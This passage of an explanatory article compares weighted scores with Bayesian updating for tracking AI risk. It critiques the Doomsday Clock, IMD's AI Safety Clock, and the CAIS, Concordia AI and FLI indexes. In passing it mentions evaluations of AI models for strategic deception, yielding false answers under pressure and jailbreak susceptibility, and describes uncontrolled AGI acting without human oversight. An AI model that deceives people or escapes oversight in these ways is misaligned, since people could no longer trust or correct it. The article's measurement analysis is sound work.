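# Weighted scores and Bayesian updating as ways of tracking AI outcomes

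## What is the difference between a score and a probability?

Several groups that monitor the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) summarize the situation in one number, such as a time on a clock or a percentage. There are two main ways to get such a number from many pieces of evidence. One is to give each piece points, often with extra weight for the important ones, and add up the points. The other is to start with the probability of an outcome and revise it using Bayes' theorem, a rule from probability theory, whenever new evidence arrives.

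A score of 62 out of 100 and a probability of 62% can look similar on a web page, but they mean different things. The probability is an estimate of how likely a particular event is. Someone who thinks it is too high can bet against it, and eventually the event either happens or doesn't. The score is a position on a scale that somebody designed. The scale may be a good one, but readers have to look up how it was built to find out what 62 means.

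### Scores that add up points

People were building scores of this kind for countries long before anyone built them for AI. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) cites a 2006 review that found more than 160 of them. An *indicator* is one measured or judged quantity used to calculate a score. In an AI tracker, an indicator might be a model's result on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) or an expert's rating of how strict a country's AI law is.

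A *composite index* is a single number made by putting several indicators on a common scale, weighting them and adding them up:

I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is the value of one indicator after *normalisation*, the conversion of different units to a common scale, and each w is that indicator's weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Take an invented index with three indicators, each already on a scale from 0 to 100. Benchmark results are at 80 with weight 0.5, reported incidents are at 60 with weight 0.3, and the weakness of the law is at 30 with weight 0.2. The index is 40 + 18 + 6 = 64. Raising the benchmark indicator by 10 raises the index by 5, whatever the values of the other two.

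There are several ways to choose the weights, and the choice can matter a good deal. One method in the OECD handbook gives each expert 100 points to share out among the indicators, then averages the results. Other methods derive the weights from statistical patterns in the data. The handbook's main example is the Technology Achievement Index, which the United Nations made from eight indicators such as patents per head, telephones and years of schooling. When the handbook applied five weighting methods to the same data for 23 countries, Korea's rank ranged from second to sixth. The handbook compares an index to a mathematical model and attributes its construction more to the modeller's craftsmanship than to accepted scientific rules.

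A *running tally* is simpler still. It is a score that somebody moves up or down by a number of points each time a piece of news arrives:

new score = old score + points

Suppose a tally stands at 40. A laboratory discloses a serious accident, and the keeper adds 5. A parliament passes a safety law, and the keeper subtracts 3, leaving 42. Anyone can recompute a composite index from today's values alone, but a tally's value depends on its starting number and every item the keeper has chosen to count since. Tallies and composite indexes are both *additive scoring rules*, which combine evidence by adding weighted points.

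Neither formula includes an event or a date. A rise in the index from 60 to 64 may well be informative, but we can't tell from the arithmetic alone what has become more likely, or by when.

### Probability as a degree of belief

Philosophers disagree about what probabilities are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts: the support that evidence lends to a claim, a person's degree of confidence in it, and a physical feature of things such as radium atoms that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Defining a probability as a frequency, the share of past cases in which the event happened, works poorly for events that happen once or not at all. The encyclopedia gives the 2020 US presidential election and the Civil War as examples. The arrival of very powerful AI seems to be another, since we can't repeat the century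 many times and count how often it happens.

A probability here is a degree of belief, meaning how confident somebody is, on a scale from 0 to 1, that a stated event will happen by a stated date. "AI goes badly" is too vague to have a usable probability, but "an accident with an AI system kills more than a thousand people before 1 January 2036" is specific enough. The statement needs a date as well as an event, because the accident is at least as likely to happen before 2050 as before 2036.

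Degrees of belief also have to obey the axioms of probability. No probability is negative, a certainty has probability 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Someone who gives the accident 10% must therefore give its absence 90%. Obeying the axioms isn't enough to make a number a probability, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that mass and length obey them too, once rescaled to total 1, but they aren't probabilities. A probability should also guide how strongly people expect things and what they decide to do.

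### Bayes' theorem in terms of odds

The *prior* is the probability of an outcome before considering a piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is its probability afterwards. When the next piece of evidence arrives, the old posterior becomes the new prior.

The calculation is easiest with *odds*. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, p/(1 − p). A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the probability again.

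The strength of the evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the outcome is coming divided by its probability if the outcome isn't coming. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless for this question, since it was equally likely either way. A ratio below 1 counts against the outcome.

Bayes' theorem, after the British cleric Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject appeared in 1764 after his death, connects the three:

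posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The proof is short. Write P(A | B) for the probability of A given B. The ordinary form of the theorem follows at once from the definition of conditional probability, and it applies to the outcome and to its absence alike:

P(outcome | evidence) = P(outcome) × P(evidence | outcome) / P(evidence)

P(no outcome | evidence) = P(no outcome) × P(evidence | no outcome) / P(evidence)

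Dividing the top line by the bottom line gives the odds form. P(evidence) cancels, which is convenient because the overall probability of the evidence is often hard to estimate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) has an example whose result can be checked by counting. Of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, about 2.4 million died that year, so the prior probability of death for an American picked at random is 0.87%, or odds of about 0.0088. Suppose we learn that this person was 75 or older. Of those who died, 57% were that old, compared with 5.6% of those who lived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of about 0.089, or a probability of 8.2%. A direct count gives the same probability, since 1.36 million of the 16.6 million people in that age group died.

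Doctors do the same calculation with test results. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a patient from a population in which 2.5% have the eye disease glaucoma, and a scan that flags 60% of people with the disease and 3% of people without it. The likelihood ratio is 60/3 = 20. The paper's guide to interpretation classes anything above 10 as a large and often conclusive increase, yet the patient probably doesn't have glaucoma. The paper calculates a posterior of 38%, or 34% without its rounding of the prior odds from 0.0256 to 0.03. The ratio stays the same however rare the disease is, but the posterior depends on both the ratio and how common the disease is.

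For a new kind of AI incident, there are no past cases from which to calculate the likelihood ratio, so someone has to estimate it by judgement. Bayes' theorem doesn't determine that estimate or the prior.

### The same evidence from three starting points

Suppose an auditor publishes a worrying audit of a new AI model, and such an audit has a 60% chance of appearing if some bad outcome is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, which counts as small on the doctors' scale. Three people read the audit. Before reading it, one gave the outcome a 1% chance, another 10% and the third 50%.

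In odds, 1% is 1:99. Multiplying by 3 gives 3:99, which is about 2.9%, a gain of about 2 points. The reader at 10% goes from 1:9 to 3:9, which is 25%, a gain of 15 points. The reader at 50% goes from 1:1 to 3:1, which is 75%, a gain of 25 points. A running tally that adds 15 points for a worrying audit would move all three by the same amount, to 16, 25 and 65.

If this seems odd, it may help to count cases. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 4% of participants solved problems like this one when the numbers came as probabilities, and 24% when they came as whole-number counts. (Three quarters still got it wrong, so the difficulty is real.) Imagine, then, 1,000 situations that look just like the present one:

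| Prior | Outcome coming: cases with a worrying audit | Outcome not coming: cases with a worrying audit | Posterior | Prior plus 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 of 10 | 198 of 990 | 6 of 204, or 2.9% | 16% |
| 10% | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 60 of 240, or 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 300 of 400, or 75% | 65% |

At a prior of 1%, nearly all the worrying audits are false alarms. The outcome is absent in 990 of the 1,000 cases, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces 198 worrying audits, compared with 6 that precede a real disaster. At a prior of 50%, the two kinds of case are equally common, and a worrying audit raises the probability much more. The gain shrinks again at high priors. Someone already at 99% moves only to 99.7%, because little doubt remains. With a likelihood ratio of 3, the largest possible gain is about 27 points, from a prior near 37%.

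This also follows from a formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The change in probability equals the prior multiplied by (r − 1), where r is the probability of the evidence if the outcome is coming, divided by its overall probability. For the reader at 1%, r is 60/20.4, or about 2.9, because a worrying audit would somewhat surprise someone who thinks disaster is very unlikely. For the reader at 50%, r is only 60/40 = 1.5, because that reader half expected the audit result. As the prior rises, r falls, and the prior times (r − 1) is small when the prior is near 0% or 100%.

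The 15-point rule matches Bayes' theorem exactly at only two priors, 10% (which rises to 25%) and 75% (which rises to 90%). Moving from 1% to 16% would require a likelihood ratio of about 19, while moving from 50% to 65% would require just under 2. So anyone who applies the rule to percentages treats the same audit as about ten times stronger evidence for a reader who starts at 1% than for one who starts at 50%. This objection applies only if the tally is meant as a percentage chance, and some people may keep one as a rough measure of bad news instead.

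Additive scoring rules are unrelated to *proper scoring rules*, which grade a probability forecast after the event. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) explains that proper scoring rules give forecasters a reason to state their true beliefs. One example is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The forecasting tournament Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

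### Where the two procedures can part

A tally that adds the logarithms of likelihood ratios to the logarithm of the prior odds gives exactly the Bayesian answer, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. Other tallies and indexes can depart from Bayes' theorem in four ways. The first is order, if the final number depends on which piece of news came first. The second is scale, because the reading of an index can depend on the units its builder chose and how the builder normalised them, whereas a likelihood ratio has no units. The third is coherence, which requires a set of probabilities to obey the axioms of probability, so that no combination of bets at those odds loses for certain. The fourth is overlap, when two pieces of evidence partly repeat each other and a careless calculation counts the shared part twice.

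## What do today's AI risk clocks and indexes calculate?

Which of these problems matters for a given tracker depends on how its makers arrive at the number, and makers differ a lot in how much of their method they publish. The five trackers described below are two clocks and three indexes built from tests or grades. A useful question for each is whether its number refers to an event and a date.

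### Two clocks

The Doomsday Clock is the oldest of the five. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a non-profit founded in 1945 by Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and scientists from the atomic bomb project, has published it since 1947. Midnight stands for global catastrophe. On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin's Science and Security Board set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, according to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). That setting still stands. The next announcement is expected in January 2027, according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026).

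The board doesn't use an equation to set the Doomsday Clock. Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's founding editor, set the time at his own discretion until his death in 1973, when the board took over. Rachel Bronson, then head of the Bulletin, explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that the time doesn't come from feeding data into computers.

The board members do look at data. An old Bulletin FAQ, reposted on the website Transcend, mentions the number and kinds of nuclear weapons and the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. But warheads and parts per million have no common unit, so the board has to convert them into minutes by discussion. In Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, Bronson describes asking experts to set nuance aside and decide whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same. The board therefore normalises and weights the data in a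 meeting, and outsiders see only the result.

The board treats AI as one concern among many, and mostly as something that makes other dangers worse. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) discusses AI in systems that advise on using nuclear weapons, AI used to design new pathogens, and AI-made disinformation that makes it harder for societies to deal with war, pandemics and climate change. It also criticizes the US government for revoking an executive order on AI safety. It doesn't discuss an AI system escaping human control, which is the main worry behind most AI trackers.

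The Clock moved four seconds closer to midnight in January. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, and AI and disinformation among the threats that had worsened. The board doesn't divide the four seconds among these threats, so the Clock can't be used to track AI risk separately. A good year for AI safety combined with a bad one for arms control could produce the same move.

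Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, written when the hands stood at three minutes to midnight, complains that the Clock doesn't measure anything. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the first one at seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye". The article also noted that the Bulletin was running out of room and asked whether it would have to start moving the hands by seconds. The Bulletin did so, and by 2020 the Clock stood at 100 seconds. The criticism seems right about the size of the moves. A panel can have good reasons to think that a year went badly, but it's hard to see what would justify moving the hands by four seconds and not two or ten.

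IMD, a business school in Lausanne, modelled its AI Safety Clock on the Bulletin's and launched it in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. It covers only "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" (AGI). AGI usually means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, and IMD says the uncontrolled kind would operate without human oversight and could cause significant harm. Midnight is the point at which such systems could become dangerous for humanity. In March 2026 IMD moved the hands two minutes forward, to 18 minutes to midnight, and the clock's page still showed that time in September.

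IMD judges how well AI reasons and solves problems (sophistication), how far it works without people (autonomy) and how far it can act on the world, including through infrastructure, social networks and weapons (execution). It draws on a dashboard that tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, along with desk research and expert opinion. IMD also considers regulation. Michael Wade, who directs the project, says effective rules could slow the clock or even turn it back.

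IMD hasn't published how it converts all this into a time. Its explanation of the March move, IMD (2026), covers six months of news. Four leading companies released flagship models within 25 days. Microsoft put AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, into the Windows taskbar. The Pentagon announced a more aggressive military AI strategy, while the European Union began enforcing its AI law. The EU's enforcement presumably counted against the move, but IMD doesn't say how many minutes it assigned to any of these events. For the next move, it says to watch whether fully autonomous agents start running continuously across organisations, and whether models begin to plan over long periods or coordinate with each other, which outsiders could at least look for.

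It's also unclear whether a weighted sum would suit IMD's own theory of risk. IMD writes that even a highly sophisticated and autonomous AI poses limited risk if it can't carry out its plans. On an invented scale from 0 to 100, an AI that scores 90 on sophistication, 90 on autonomy and 0 on execution would average 60, which looks fairly alarming. Multiplying the three scores as fractions gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0 = 0, which is closer to what IMD describes. The average is high because a sum lets a high value on one indicator make up for a low value on another, a property that index builders call *compensability*. IMD's experts may allow for this when they set the time, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

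IMD says it doesn't claim to predict uncontrolled AGI, and compares trying to do so to betting on a lottery that may not have a ticket. It calls the probabilities that well-known people give mostly speculative opinions and describes its own approach as more rigorous. This seems only partly fair. IMD's inputs are certainly broader than one person's hunch. But IMD defends its use of several experts by citing research in which combined assessments are more accurate. An assessment can only be accurate about something that has a right answer, and nobody could ever find out whether the true time in March was 20 minutes to midnight or 18.

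### Two indexes of test results

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit in San Francisco, does publish its rule. Its Risk Index gives each AI model the plain average of its scores on six tests, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced it in late 2025 as part of a dashboard that also ranks models by ability. The tests are:

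- the refusal set of the Virology Capabilities Test, on how useful a model is for biology questions whose answers could serve medicine or a weapon
- Agent Red Teaming, on how well a model withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make it break its rules
- a miscalibration score from Humanity's Last Exam, on whether a model is overconfident about hard academic questions
- MASK, on how easily pressure makes a model give answers it knows to be false
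- Machiavelli, on strategic deception in text-based scenarios
- TextQuests Harm, on deliberately harmful actions in text adventure games.

A plain average gives the six tests equal weight. Each point on any test adds a sixth of a point to the index, so a point of overconfidence about exam questions counts as much as a point of helpfulness with dangerous virology. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the safest score, 33.6. A model could get that index by scoring 33.6 on every test, or by scoring 90 on the virology test and about 22 on each of the other five, though most people would worry more about the second model.

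The index also doesn't measure how capable a model is, except where a test happens to involve capability. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the dashboard's two ability rankings at launch and came ninth on the Risk Index. CAIS keeps the rankings separate, so readers have to combine them themselves.

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, combines capability and safety results in its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform covers models from 15 developers and gives each model a separate Risk Index for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each index rises with a model's capabilities and falls with its safety. The capability tests include exploiting software vulnerabilities and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The safety measures include the share of harmful requests a model refuses and how well it resists 31 jailbreak methods.

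The rule for combining two such scores strongly affects the result. Suppose one model scores 90 for both capability and safety, and another scores 50 for both. Averaging capability with the shortfall in safety (100 minus the safety score) gives both models a risk score of 50, from (90 + 10)/2 and (50 + 50)/2. Multiplying capability by the shortfall as a fraction gives 90 × 0.1 = 9 for the first model and 50 × 0.5 = 25 for the second, which makes the less capable model nearly three times as risky. Multiplying assumes that good safeguards cancel most of the danger from a capable model, which someone who expects attackers to get around the safeguards might not accept.

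Concordia AI also reports a Risk Pareto Frontier, which doesn't need a rule for joining capability and safety scores. A model is on the frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most models on the frontier are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In Concordia AI's tests, these score far higher on capability than other models and about the same on safety. Because the frontier doesn't join the two scores, it can't rank the models on it against each other.

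Concordia AI's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that over a year the cumulative maximum Risk Index had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The cumulative maximum is the highest index any model has reached so far, so it can never fall. In the same report, the GPT and Claude models stayed at low risk throughout, while DeepSeek's risk rose and then fell in three of the four areas, a decline the maximum doesn't reflect. The maximum is a reasonable measure of the most dangerous model anyone can get hold of, since an old model doesn't go away when its maker releases a safer one, but it is a poor guide to whether the typical new model is getting riskier.

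### A report card for companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies rather than models. The summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The indicators fall into six domains, including current harms, safety frameworks (a company's published rules for handling dangerous models) and "existential safety", meaning preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

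The calculation has three steps. Seven independent experts read the evidence, and each gives every company a letter grade in the domains that match their expertise. FLI turns the letters into numbers as American universities do, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades within each domain. Then it averages the six domains. This is the summer 2026 result:

| Company | Score | Grade |
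|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

FLI sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so most of the weighting depends on the reviewers' judgement, and FLI keeps their individual grades confidential. The six domains have equal weights, but information sharing has ten indicators and safety frameworks has four. If a reviewer weighed the indicators within each domain equally, each one on safety frameworks would count for 1/24 of the total and each one on information sharing for 1/60. Domain grades can also compensate for each other. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing partly offsets its D+ for existential safety, which is the weakest domain across the industry.

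The letters are coarser than the scores. They appear to be rounded down, since Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to the C+ it received. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C in this one, with a score 0.02 below the C+ boundary. A reader who sees only the letters could easily overestimate the change.

Scores can also be calculated with fixed weights. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published a sheet on how companies identify risks, with a percentage weight for every item. Risk identification is worth 25% of the whole rating, the classification of known risks is worth 40% of that, and good coverage of the risks in the literature is worth half of that, so this criterion is worth 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 5% of the rating. Anybody can recompute the totals from such a sheet, or see how they change if the 40% becomes 30%. A panel without fixed weights can consider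 things the designers of a sheet didn't foresee, but two panellists may grade by different standards. FLI acknowledges this trade-off among its limitations.

I think a more serious limitation is that the index relies mostly on what companies choose to publish. FLI says this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't verify individual claims. The five companies that answered its survey took the top five places. Answering is itself one of the 37 indicators, and the answers give reviewers more to reward, though careful companies may also be more willing to answer surveys.

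### Sorting the numbers by type

Three other types of number appear in discussions of AI risk. The first is a running tally, such as the consultant Alan Thompson's countdown to AGI, a percentage that goes up with the news. The second is an average of many people's forecasts, such as those collected by the forecasting site Metaculus and the expert panel LEAP. The third is an *elicited probability*, a person's estimate of how likely an outcome is, whether requested or volunteered. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, recently put the odds that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

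| Type | Examples | What changes the number | Names an event? | Names a date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock set by a panel | Doomsday Clock, IMD's clock | The panel's view of recent events | Loosely | No |
| Index of present conditions | CAIS's, Concordia AI's and FLI's indexes | New test results or grades | No | No |
| Running tally | Thompson's countdown | The keeper's view of each piece of news | Yes | No |
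| Average of forecasts | Metaculus, LEAP | Forecasters changing their minds | Yes, question by question | Usually |
| Elicited probability | Hubinger's figure | One person changing their mind | Yes | Sometimes |

The types overlap a little. IMD presents each new time as a move from the previous one and justifies the move by what has happened since, so its clock also resembles a running tally with unpublished points. Elicited probabilities can also be vague. Hubinger's has a deadline, but "more than 10%" is a lower limit, not a single number. Among the estimates that IMD quotes, Geoffrey Hinton's 10% chance of human extinction covers the next 30 years and assumes no strict regulation, while Elon Musk's 20–30% chance of an existential catastrophe has no date.

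### What the makers want the numbers for

None of the five trackers is presented as giving the probability of a catastrophe, so it would be unfair to judge them only by whether they do. The clocks are meant to get attention. Bronson attributes the Doomsday Clock's success to its being simple and blunt, and to its giving people something to talk about when the science is off-putting. In its old answers, the Bulletin says that the Clock isn't a forecasting tool and that the board studies past events and existing trends. IMD wants to reach the general public as well as business leaders, so it takes its clock to the mainstream media. A time to midnight probably reaches the public better than a table of 37 indicators would.

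Some trackers also provide a record over time, which is useful only if the method stays the same. FLI publishes its index twice a year and kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, adding two on safety incidents and military use. The Doomsday Clock has the longest record, but it began as a warning about nuclear weapons and now also covers climate change, biology and AI. Its settings of seven minutes to midnight in 1947 and 85 seconds in 2026 therefore reflect different sets of risks.

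The indexes are best at comparing companies or models. CAIS runs the same tests on every model itself, and FLI gives its reviewers the same standards for every company. But Mistral, a French developer that came last, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that FLI's approach penalizes open-source efforts. Mistral releases the weights of its models, the numbers that determine how they behave, so customers can adapt the models and add their own safety controls.

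The objection is partly right. One FLI indicator is whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by further training, which is very hard for a company that gives its weights away. But this explains only part of Mistral's low score. FLI also faults Mistral for having no published safety framework, for leaders who play down the most serious risks, and for weak scores on safety benchmarks. Alibaba, which also releases open models, scored more than twice as high.

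FLI gives each company a grade and a list of recommendations. For example, it asks OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI couldn't derive that recommendation from a 10% chance of catastrophe, even if the estimate were a good one.

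## When does adding up points give the same answer as Bayes' theorem?

Unlike the totals of the five trackers, a sum of points can be converted into a probability if the points are logarithms. Take the odds form of Bayes' theorem with two pieces of evidence, whose likelihood ratios are LR₁ and LR₂:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂

Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log LR₁ + log LR₂

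The logarithm of the odds is the *log-odds*, and the logarithm of a likelihood ratio is the *weight of evidence*. The second formula is a running tally that starts at the prior log-odds and adds points for each item of news, with negative points for news that counts against the outcome.

In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician Good assumes that the weight of a piece of evidence depends only on how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. He also assumes that the final probability of the hypothesis depends only on that weight and the initial probability. It follows that the weight must rise with the likelihood ratio. If we also want weights to add up, the weight must be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, apart from the choice of unit.

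A convenient unit is the *deciban*, which is 10 times the logarithm to base 10:

| Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Moves 10% to | Moves 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | −10 | 1.1% | 9% |
| 1/3 | −4.8 | 3.6% | 25% |
| 1/2 | −3.0 | 5.3% | 33% |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 18% | 67% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 31% | 80% |
| 10 | 10 | 53% | 91% |

A tally of this kind gives the Bayesian answer under four conditions:

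1. The points for each item are proportional to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Any unit will do if every item uses the same one.
2. The tally starts at the log-odds of the prior. Starting at zero amounts to a prior of 50%.
3. The items are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know whether the outcome is coming, one item tells us nothing about another. Items that partly repeat each other break this condition.
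4. Anyone who wants a probability reads it off a *logistic curve*, the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds back into probabilities. For a total of S decibans, p = 1/(1 + 10^(−S/10)). A total of 0 is 50%, 20 is 99% and −20 is 1%.

### Turing's tally

The mathematician Alan Turing used such tallies to break German ciphers in the Second World War. His secret paper on the method, *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015), reached the public long after his death. It explains the idea with some invented medical statistics. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, or −6 decibans. We then learn three things about a dead man:

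| Evidence | If heart failure | If another cause | Ratio | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 10 |

The evidence comes to 18.1 decibans. Subtracting 6 for the prior leaves 12.1, which is odds of about 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. Without the prior, the same evidence would give 64 to 1, or 98%.

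A Vigenère cipher shifts every letter in a column of text by the same number of places. To test a particular shift, Turing undid it, looked up a whole-number score for each letter that came out, and added the scores. Letters common in English had positive scores and rare ones had negative scores. In one trial, three S's together added 17 points and a single Q subtracted 26. The column's total was −17 half-decibans, a ratio of about 1 to 7 against that shift. Turing noted that treating the letters as independent was "not quite correct, but is a useful approximation".

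*A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) traces the unit's name to Banbury, the town whose printers supplied the score sheets. Good, who was Turing's statistical assistant, had the idea of rounding entries to the nearest half-deciban, which saved writing and eyestrain. He thought a deciban, a ratio of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. If he was right, someone scoring evidence about AI outcomes in decibans would lose little by using whole numbers.

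### Scoring events that don't happen

Someone who updates a tally only when news arrives gives zero points to events that don't happen, but under Bayes' theorem their absence usually counts as evidence. The worrying audit has a 60% chance of appearing if the outcome is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't, so its likelihood ratio is 3, or +4.8 decibans. If the period ends without such an audit, the ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, or −3.0 decibans, which should lower a starting probability of 10% to 5.3%.

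Leaving out the absences can quickly make a tally badly wrong. Suppose a keeper starts with a prior of 10% and lists ten possible warning signs for the coming year, each with those same chances and all conditionally independent. If the outcome isn't coming, about two of the ten signs will appear anyway. A keeper who scores only those two multiplies the odds by 3 × 3 = 9 and moves from 10% to 50%, then to 90% after a second year like the first. A keeper who also scores the eight absences multiplies the odds by 9/256 and ends the first year at 0.4%.

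With these numbers, seeing three of the ten signs lowers the probability and seeing four raises it. A year with three worrying events can therefore be good news, but the person keeping score can know that only if they wrote down the full list in advance.

Turing found a property of likelihood ratios that helps catch this mistake: if a hypothesis is false, the average ratio in its favour is exactly 1. Good's example is a loaded die that shows a six one third of the time. Each six has a ratio of 2 in favour of loading, and each other number has a ratio of 4/5. For a fair die, the average is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. Anyone who counts only the sixes will become convinced that every die is loaded. For the audit, the average is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. Someone who ignores absences gets 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so the odds drift upwards even when the hypothesis is false.

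The error is smaller for signs that are rare either way. A sign with a 3% chance of appearing if the outcome is coming and 1% if it isn't also has a ratio of 3 when it appears, but its absence has a ratio of 0.98, which barely changes the odds. The ratio for a sign's appearance therefore doesn't determine the ratio for its absence, and the scorekeeper needs both probabilities.

### Medical point scores

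Doctors have built scores along these lines since at least the 1970s. *The Logical Analysis of Clinical Medicine, Part One* (Card, 1975), a teaching film made at the University of London, takes the word "indicant" from Good and uses it for any piece of evidence that bears on a disease. The film follows a 45-year-old man with jaundice. As findings are added one at a time, the calculated probability of cancer rises until the fifth, his history of taking drugs. Jaundice caused by a drug then becomes by far the most likely explanation. Its probability ends at 98.5%, and it was the correct diagnosis.

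In 1984 David Spiegelhalter and R. P. Knill-Jones published a way of turning such calculations into a short list of points. They worked on dyspepsia, or indigestion, and in *Taking a calculated risk* (1987) Spiegelhalter, Crean and colleagues used 14 simple questions to assess the chance of an ulcer. In the version doctors use now, the builder first calculates two likelihood ratios for each sign, one for its presence and one for its absence. The builder then fits a logistic regression, a statistical model whose output is a log-odds. According to *Comparison of predictive models for hepatitis C co-infection among HIV patients*, the regression multiplies each log ratio by its own shrinkage factor, which adjusts for the other signs. Finally, the builder rounds the natural logarithms of the adjusted ratios to whole numbers.

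Yango, Tshomba and colleagues (2024) did this in *Development of a clinical prediction score for Ebola virus disease screening*, using the records of 3,698 patients in the Congolese town of Beni, 571 of whom had Ebola. Among the patients with Ebola, 61% reported contact with a sick person, compared with 17% of the others, so contact resembles the imaginary audit. It scores +1 if present and −1 if absent. Weakness scores 0 if present, since most of the patients without Ebola were weak too, and −1 if absent. Bleeding gums score +2 if present and 0 if absent, because few patients had them, with or without Ebola.

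Rounding to whole points loses accuracy. The adjusted ratios for contact (3.83) and bleeding gums (4.78) are close, but contact gets one point and bleeding gums gets two. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The Ebola score has no starting value, because health workers only compare the total with a cut-off to decide whom to isolate. Converting the total to a probability would require the prior. A total of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. In Beni, where 15.4% of those screened had Ebola, a person with that total had a 57% chance of having it. In Butembo, where 6.2% had it, the chance was 33%.

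*PE-SCORE*, which estimates the danger to patients with a blood clot in the lungs, does have a starting value. In *Development and validation of a prognostic tool*, the underlying formula starts at −2.91 in natural log-odds, so a patient with none of the nine risk factors has a probability of about 5%. The cruder bedside version gives 1 point for an irregular heartbeat, which multiplies the odds by 4.00, and 2 points for poor kidney function, which multiplies them by 5.37. One attraction of the second point for kidney function was that it made the scale run from 0 to 10, as many medical scales do, which is reasonable in an emergency room but unrelated to the evidence.

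### Why flat points do little harm near 50%

Adding flat percentage points, like the 15 for a worrying audit, goes further wrong from some starting points than from others. To see where, write L for the log-odds in natural logarithms:

L = ln p − ln(1 − p)

Differentiating gives dL/dp = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)). Turning this upside down, for a small change:

change in p ≈ p(1 − p) × change in L

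The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.21 when p is 30% or 70%. At 2% it is only 0.0196, about a thirteenth of its value at 50%. A given piece of evidence therefore moves the probability by nearly the same number of points across the middle of the scale, and by much less near the ends.

Suppose a keeper adds 5 points for every mildly bad item of news. That is exactly right at 50% if each item has a likelihood ratio of 11/9, or about 1.2. Here is what happens from other starting points:

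| Start | One item, Bayes | One item, flat points | Five items, Bayes | Five items, flat points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 73% | 75% |
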